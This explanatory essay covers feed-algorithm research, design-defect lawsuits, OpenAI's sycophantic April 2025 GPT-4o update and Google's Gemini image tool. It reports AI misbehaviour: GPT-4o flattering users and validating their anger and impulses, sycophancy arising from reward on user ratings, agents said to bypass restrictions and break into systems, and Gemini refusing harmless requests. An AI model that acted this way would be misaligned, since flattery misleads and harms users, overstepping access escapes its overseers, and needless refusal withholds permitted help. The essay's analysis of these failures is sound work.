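Outsiders could not check Facebook's internal research, but Milli and colleagues audited Twitter without the company's help. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not pick out the most striking results afterwards. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

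The team compared the tweets the algorithm selected with the second set, the latest tweets from followed accounts, to estimate what the algorithm added. This comparison was needed because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will have an angry feed under almost any ranking.

Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. They reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they felt about their political opponents after reading it. The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary).

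| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

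If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than about 68 per cent of the recent tweets. Readers also felt slightly happier, as the team had predicted, but they felt angrier, sadder and more anxious too, when the team had expected the opposite.

The last two rows matter most for the dispute over engagement. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, yet users said they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. At least on politics, what held their attention differed from what they said they wanted. This counts against the argument a company can make that people click on what they want and critics are only objecting to other people's taste.

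Milli and colleagues then built a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Hostility fell mainly because the feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side, along with many other tweets from political opponents, while attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. A company that ranked posts by what people asked for might therefore make feeds both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this side effect. However, a pool of 20 tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, is a poor guide to what a platform could find among millions.

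The audit covered only one period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Readers' feelings just after seeing a tweet may also fade within hours.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to post things that fitted their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

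Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but the posts they replied to matched their values less well, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who keeps answering posts that annoy them could be training the algorithm to show them more, as in the three-post example. However, the study did not test this explanation by changing the weight, and it had only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies for studying participants' own behaviour.

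### Whether changing the feed changes people

An angrier feed harms politics only if it changes what people think or do. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. Some users got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not change detectably over three months.

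In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the theory that people become extreme because they hear only from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the treatment group's share of content from politically like-minded sources from about 54 per cent to 36 per cent. They found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. Meta's researchers took part, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

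Newer experiments did change attitudes, but only slightly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the effect of hostile posts on X. The team used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, then moved them down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer such posts for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The 1,256 participants did not use X significantly less in either case.

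Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings in a longer trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved toxic ones down. Another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. In recent decades, that gap has widened by about the same amount every two and a half years. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

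These results conflict less with the earlier ones than the headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations on their index of hostility between parties, far too small for the earlier experiment to have detected. An effect this small also calls for some caution. The team tested ten main outcomes, and even if none of the rankings had any effect, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent outcomes would pass the usual significance test. However, the result agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues, which makes a fluke less likely.

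The trial is also relevant to Facebook's worry about losing engagement. Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, so a platform's existing ranking evidently isn't always the best one, even for the platform. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes, so users as well as platforms would give something up for calmer politics.

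The 2023 results may also have been weak because researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off changed no political attitudes, much as in the Meta study. But people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on did not change people's feelings towards the two parties.

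The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those users would keep seeing the activists' posts after switching the algorithm off, which may explain why switching it off had no effect. But the two groups also differed from the start. Only a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who actively choose it may respond differently.

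This doesn't prove that X's owner, Elon Musk, built his politics into the feed. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company, and conservative posts may just have drawn more reactions. Parscale's charge against Facebook likewise inferred an intention from an effect. Whether the shift in opinions is a harm is a separate question, and the answer should be the same whichever way they moved.

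None of these experiments could measure the effect of changing a platform's feed for everybody. The Polish party said it had turned negative because the ranking rewarded attacks. It would have no reason to stop if only a few thousand people got a gentler feed, so changing the ranking for a whole country could have a larger effect than any of these experiments found.

### From design choice to product defect

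In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post, because it generally prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher of other people's words. Lawyers for families who blamed social media for their children's depression or self-harm therefore had to base their claims on something the companies had made themselves.

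They found a model in a case against Snapchat, an app that let users add their current speed to a photo or video. The parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that this feature encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead because the parents were suing the company as the designer of a product and their claim did not depend on anyone's posts.

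Under the design defect theory, a company is liable if its product's design creates an unreasonable danger that a feasible alternative would have reduced. Applied to social media, the theory covers features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, frequent notifications and face-altering filters. A plaintiff has to prove the design choice, the harm and the mechanism connecting them, but not that the company intended to hurt anyone. Evidence that the company knew of the danger can increase the damages.

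The first of these cases to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child, and that this had worsened her mental health. Meta blamed her troubled home life. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed or operated their platforms and had failed to warn of the dangers, and that this was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million to punish the companies. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

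A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. It found that the company had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The sum is far larger because the jury imposed a penalty for each of thousands of violations of consumer law. But this verdict is a weaker test of the design theory, since a company can break a law against misleading people however its product is designed.

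In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In July Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and so did YouTube (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and plaintiffs have begun to make similar claims about chatbots.

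The Los Angeles jurors had to judge each platform's design or operation as a whole, not each feature separately, so a company trying to comply with the verdict could not tell from it whether to change its notifications, endless feed or ranking.

### Can a court separate design from speech?

The companies argue that a feed's design can't be separated from the posts it shows. Nobody would keep scrolling through blank pages, they say, so the posts must be part of the reason a teenager can't stop. On this view, the design theory is a way around both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects a company's freedom to decide what to publish. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards.

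The plaintiffs' best reply is that a company can stop sending notifications at night, check users' ages properly or let parents set a time limit without removing or changing any post. The Los Angeles jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen. The comparison with tobacco that plaintiffs often make is imperfect, because a feed delivers speech rather than nicotine, but a rule about when an app may send notifications isn't censorship in any ordinary sense.

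Engagement ranking is a much harder case, because changing a weight is meant to change which posts people see. In 2023 the federal judge handling many of the other lawsuits considered each feature separately. She let claims about weak parental controls and poor age checks go ahead, but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote engagement. If higher courts agree with her, the theory will apply to features such as parental controls and age checks, but not to ranking.

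Plaintiffs still have an opening, because the Supreme Court expressly left undecided how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, regardless of what posts say. A company that defends its ranking as editorial judgement has to explain what the judgement was, and counting comments 30 times as much as likes does not much resemble an editor's decision. But a law that dictated the weights would let a government decide which posts rise. Republicans who suspected Facebook of burying conservative videos and Democrats who distrust X would both have reason to fear that.

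### How strong is the evidence of addiction?

The other main objection is that jurors were asked to decide a question scientists have not settled. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses has no entry for social media addiction. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Many studies find that heavy users are more often depressed, but depressed teenagers may also turn to their phones more.

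Plaintiffs can answer that a small average effect may hide serious harm to a few. If a feature lowered the well-being of one teenager in 50 by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which would probably be too small to detect even in an experiment as large as Nyhan and colleagues'. In a country with 20 million teenage users, 400,000 would be much worse off. A jury also sees evidence about the plaintiff that isn't available in any survey, including her medical records and years of data on how she used the apps.

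That reply shows only that the harm could exist without appearing in the averages, not that it happened to this plaintiff. No one could observe how her life would have gone with a differently designed app and the same home life, so the jurors had to judge whether she would have been better off. Reasonable people could differ about that.

The evidence is firmer that small changes to recommendations affect how much people use a platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of the recommendations a user received. Total use rose by about 2 per cent during the week of the campaign, and use at night rose by nearly 15 per cent. Some effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. Design choices could plausibly harm health through lost sleep, which researchers can measure without first agreeing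 on a definition of addiction.

But the experiment measured viewing, not sleep or health. The feed experiments that measured well-being, by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, found no effect, but they studied adults and changed which posts people saw, not whether the feed ended or the phone sent notifications at night. A better test would recruit a large group of willing teenagers, with their parents' consent, and switch off autoplay and night-time notifications for a random half. It would leave the ranking unchanged and record sleep and mood for several months. Meta and YouTube could run it more easily than anyone else.

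## ChatGPT's flattering update

Facebook's software used likes and comments to choose among posts that people had already written. A chatbot company can use its customers' reactions to change what the chatbot writes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version praised users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

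OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) three days later. Most of what outsiders know about the training and the decision to launch comes from these accounts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, but some of its admissions were embarrassing, which makes the accounts easier to believe.

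The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Besides complimenting people, the model encouraged their anger, doubts and low moods, and urged them to act on impulse.

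### How user ratings can outweigh candour

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains a model to write replies that score higher on a combination of reward signals. These signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

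OpenAI has not published the formula. The simplest version would be a weighted sum, like the one that ranks a social media feed:

reward = (weight of primary signal × primary score) + (weight of thumbs × thumbs score) + …

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether she should put her savings into a café in a village that already has three. A candid reply mentions the competition and suggests trying a market stall first, while a flattering one calls the plan brave and visionary. The candid reply scores 0.80 on the primary signal, which covers things like accuracy, and the flattering one scores 0.60. But their thumbs scores, the share of users who would give each reply a thumbs-up, are 0.50 and 0.90.

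| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% primary, 20% thumbs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% primary, 40% thumbs | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once the thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight. The candid reply still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin, but that signal now has less weight. OpenAI gives a similar account of the real update. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

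The thumbs were one of several changes. OpenAI also altered how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but together they may have made the model more flattering. For example, suppose the engineers also try a signal that rewards replies for sounding personal, on which the candid reply scores 0.50 and the flattering one 0.80. If this signal gets 20 per cent of the weight and the primary signal 80, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.64. It also wins if the thumbs alone get 20 per cent. But if the engineers add both at 20 per cent each, the primary signal drops to 60 per cent and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.68.

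This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment". The company could test it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, changing nothing else, and counting the flattering answers. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either account. The accounts also differ slightly about the thumbs ratings. In the first, OpenAI says it already used them to teach its models. In the second, it describes them as an additional reward signal introduced with this update. Both could be true if earlier models had learned from the ratings in some other way.

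It is easier to explain why the ratings would favour flattery. The would-be café owner rates the reply moments after reading it, but she learns only months later whether the advice was any good. Her rating, like other preference data, records that she liked the answer but not why. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is probably true of broken code but much less so of unwelcome advice.

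There is some evidence of the same pattern at Anthropic, a rival company. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 were severe cases, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion.

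### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI checked the new model in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
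| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec already discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had tests for deception and false statements, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a release.

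The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it partly repeated the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users would rate highly, and then checked whether users rated the answers highly. In the café example, a trial based on thumbs-up ratings would favour the flattering reply by 90 per cent to 50. To discover that the advice was bad, the company would have needed a measure that did not depend on the user's immediate reaction, such as a panel of small-business advisers.

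The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, although some were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. The update had done well in every formal test, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because a few people had misgivings they couldn't quantify. OpenAI launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The decision to launch the update is fairly good evidence of what OpenAI valued. The company put its users' approval ahead of its testers' unease, at least for an update that it expected to be subtle. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI was pursuing profit. People who like a chatbot presumably use it more and are more willing to pay for it, so either a desire to please users or a desire for revenue could explain the launch. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if OpenAI had ever had to choose between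 an update that users preferred and one that made them stay longer.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers can change how people judge their own behaviour. The team first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

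Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. In both experiments, people who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought the answers were better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

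So a company that tested these two kinds of chatbot on user approval would have chosen the one that made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. The result also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's first remedies, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because someone may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that persuaded her a quarrel was all her brother's fault.

The experiments measured what people said they would do soon after reading the answers, not whether they later apologised. Some people who seek advice about a quarrel are in the right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. The chatbots tested were not the April version of GPT-4o, so the results indicate the kind of effect it may have had but not its size.

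Steve Rathje and colleagues reached similar conclusions about politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). Across three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they saw the disagreeing one as highly biased.

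The team concluded that people's attitudes shifted because the chatbot gave them only one side's facts, and that they enjoyed the conversation because it validated them. If that is right, a friendly chatbot that also told people what the other side would say might do less harm without losing many customers.

Researchers have much less evidence about severe harm, such as delusions or suicide. They could not ethically assign vulnerable people at random to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, so they rely on case histories and comparisons between heavy and light users. A four-week MIT Media Lab study, cited in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants largely chose how long to talk, and lonely people may choose to talk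 longer.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to take its expert testers more seriously, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had said in its first account that users would be able to choose among several default personalities.

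Some of these changes are visible. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them, so by then it had a test for sycophancy. GPT-5 also came with a choice of preset personalities. In October 2025 the company said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. These are OpenAI's own claims, and a low score on prompts written to provoke flattery doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid flattering someone over weeks of conversation.

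Outsiders can learn that bad behaviour blocks a launch only if OpenAI holds back a model and says so. The nearest example may be OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models until it had added safeguards and made "alignment improvements", according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The company will evidently accept some delays over safety, but holding back a routine update that its users had liked would be a closer test of the 2025 promise. The promise of early trials for volunteers is too vague to test, since OpenAI said only that it would offer them "in some cases".

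OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, and users continued to reward warmth. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many people complained that they missed the older model. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of those customers may have missed the model's style or abilities rather than its flattery, but the episode shows that making a chatbot less agreeable can have a commercial cost.

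### The Model Spec of October 2026

Companies can also write down the values they want a model to follow. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had opened with the company's own goals, which included protecting it from "legal and reputational harm". This was unusually frank about self-interest, and the goal gave OpenAI its own reason to avoid another episode like the one in April.

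Several of the five values conflict with sycophancy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. OpenAI found in 2025 that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, and this guidance could help.

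OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The would-be café owner wants encouragement, but she also wants to keep her savings. A model that follows the Spec should presumably give more weight to her savings and tell her about the competition. But if engineers reward it heavily for thumbs-up ratings, they train it to encourage her.

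In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Sycophancy is often a hard case, because a reply can be kind and mostly true but still leave out what the user needs to hear.

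A better Spec would not be enough in any case. The version in force in April 2025 told models not to agree with everything, yet OpenAI still released the flattering update. OpenAI itself wrote that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company also says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 version and that it is looking for training methods that would help.

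The Spec mostly describes what a model should do, but people choose the reward signals used to train it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the document also contains public commitments about the intent behind OpenAI's training and limits on how it deploys models. Such a commitment could directly address the cause of the 2025 episode, for example by capping the weight of user approval in training on personal advice. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to that cap only if it published its reward weights or let an auditor inspect them.

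### Lawsuits over chatbots

More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Many claims against chatbot companies follow the design defect theory that plaintiffs have used against social media. Chatbot companies have a weaker defence under Section 230 than social media platforms, because their own models write the answers. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

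The best-known early case was against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company designed its chatbots to seem like real people and let children form intense attachments to them without proper safeguards. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

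Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families, on undisclosed terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the settlement doesn't establish that the design caused the boy's death.

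The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into confiding in it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that he violated its terms by evading its safety measures, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' claims about the conversations could be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers in between.

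### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, but his complaint resembles what many critics on the left say about technology companies. He alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety, and he wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and defective design. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law.

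According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI designed sycophancy to draw users into longer conversations, which provide more training data and sell subscriptions. The complaint also objects to several other design choices:

- ChatGPT refers to itself as "I" and imitates emotion, which may lead people to treat it as a friend.
- It suggests further directions for a conversation, which can prolong use.
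- It remembers personal details by default.
- Anyone can use the free version without an age check, and parental controls work only if the family links its accounts.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI brought forward the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. If the state can prove this, it will have good evidence that the company put speed first in that launch. But the 2025 update was a separate decision, which OpenAI made after its tests had gone well.

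The evidence that OpenAI wanted sycophancy is thinner. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but people may simply ask more questions whose right answer is yes. The state also cites the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one.

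Brooks's logs are strong evidence that a user can receive almost constant agreement, but they don't show why the model behaved that way. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the April update within days. A company that wanted as much flattery as possible probably wouldn't have withdrawn it, though embarrassment might also explain the decision. To prove its theory, the state would need something like an internal memo showing that staff knew sycophancy increased use and decided to keep it for that reason.

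OpenAI's admissions could help a plaintiff harmed by the April update claim negligence or defective design, neither of which depends on intent. The company admitted that it had no launch test for a risk its staff had discussed and that it overrode its testers' doubts. It also had a safer alternative in the earlier version, which it restored in about a day. Florida's complaint is much vaguer about alternatives. It proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" but doesn't specify whether that means removing the memory, the friendly tone or the suggested next topics.

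OpenAI's public replies have been general. In Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, a spokesperson expressed sympathy for bereaved families and said the company was "committed to getting this right". In September 2026 another spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that OpenAI wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

So far the two sides have fought mainly over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back without deciding whether ChatGPT is defective, ruling that the court had no jurisdiction over these state claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

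On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and ChatGPT. Much of his motion concerns the collection of children's data and AI agents that bypassed restrictions or broke into other organisations' systems. These may be good reasons for a court to act, but they have little to do with flattery. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the suit to be influential even if it fails. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) he writes that other plaintiffs will probably use it as a model and that it shows lawmakers what they might prohibit.

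### Deaths and delusions before and after the update

The complaint names several people who died, killed others or became deluded after using GPT-4o, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The dates rule out the April update as the cause of some of the best-known cases, though a reader could easily conclude that it was to blame. Raine died on the day that Altman spoke at the TED2025 conference, before the release began on 24 April. A gunman who had consulted ChatGPT killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had restored the older version.

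These dates suggest that the ordinary GPT-4o could be dangerously agreeable too, since Brooks became deluded while using a version that OpenAI considered more balanced. But a plaintiff in such a case would have to show what was wrong with the ordinary design, and OpenAI's two accounts deal mainly with the update.

The cases also involve different alleged failures. The gunman is said to have asked ChatGPT for facts about weapons and crowds, which it supplied. Another young man died after ChatGPT allegedly told him a combination of drugs was safe. Better refusals or more accurate medical answers might have made a difference in these two cases, but a less flattering tone might not have. In Brooks's case, by contrast, constant agreement is the most obvious explanation for what happened.

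Even a complete chat log doesn't show what a suicidal teenager would have done if the chatbot had argued with him, or if he had never used one. Courts will have to judge that case by case, as the Los Angeles jury did with social media.

There seems to be no published evidence that the update itself seriously harmed any identifiable person. That may be partly because nobody outside OpenAI could look for such a person. If the update had led one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users to make a disastrous decision, it would have affected 500 people, but at a rate too low to show up in a small user trial. OpenAI could search the conversations from those days for users who said they were leaving a job, a marriage or a course of treatment, and ask those who were willing what happened next.

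## Google's image generator and the US order against "woke AI"

Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety. Other conservatives object that technology companies put diversity ahead of accuracy. Their best-known example is the image generator that Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. As in the arguments about cost and engagement, the complaint is that a company built something it cared about into a model and gave its users worse results. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order, based on this argument, that limits which AI models the federal government may buy.

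### What Gemini produced

Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. Some users accused the tool of bias against white people, according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

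Google's explanation came the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), where Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, described two errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

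The tuning was meant to correct a real bias in earlier image generators, which often answered a request for a doctor or a chief executive with a picture of a white man. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and large collections of these overrepresent some countries and tend to show certain jobs with one sex or race. Suppose 80 of every 100 captioned photographs of doctors show a white person. A model that copied this proportion would give four white doctors to about 41 per cent of the people who asked for four pictures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a model that favoured the most typical picture would do so more often. Many of Google's users around the world would have found such a tool less useful.

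### How one rule can help doctors and spoil Vikings

Google did not publish its method, but one simple way to vary ethnicity would be for software to add a randomly chosen one to every request for a person before the image model receives it. With four equally likely ethnicities, a request for four doctors will usually produce a mixed group. So will a request for four Vikings, since the chance that all four are white is only 1 in 256. The rule fails for Vikings because they were mostly white, whereas a request for doctors leaves ethnicity open.

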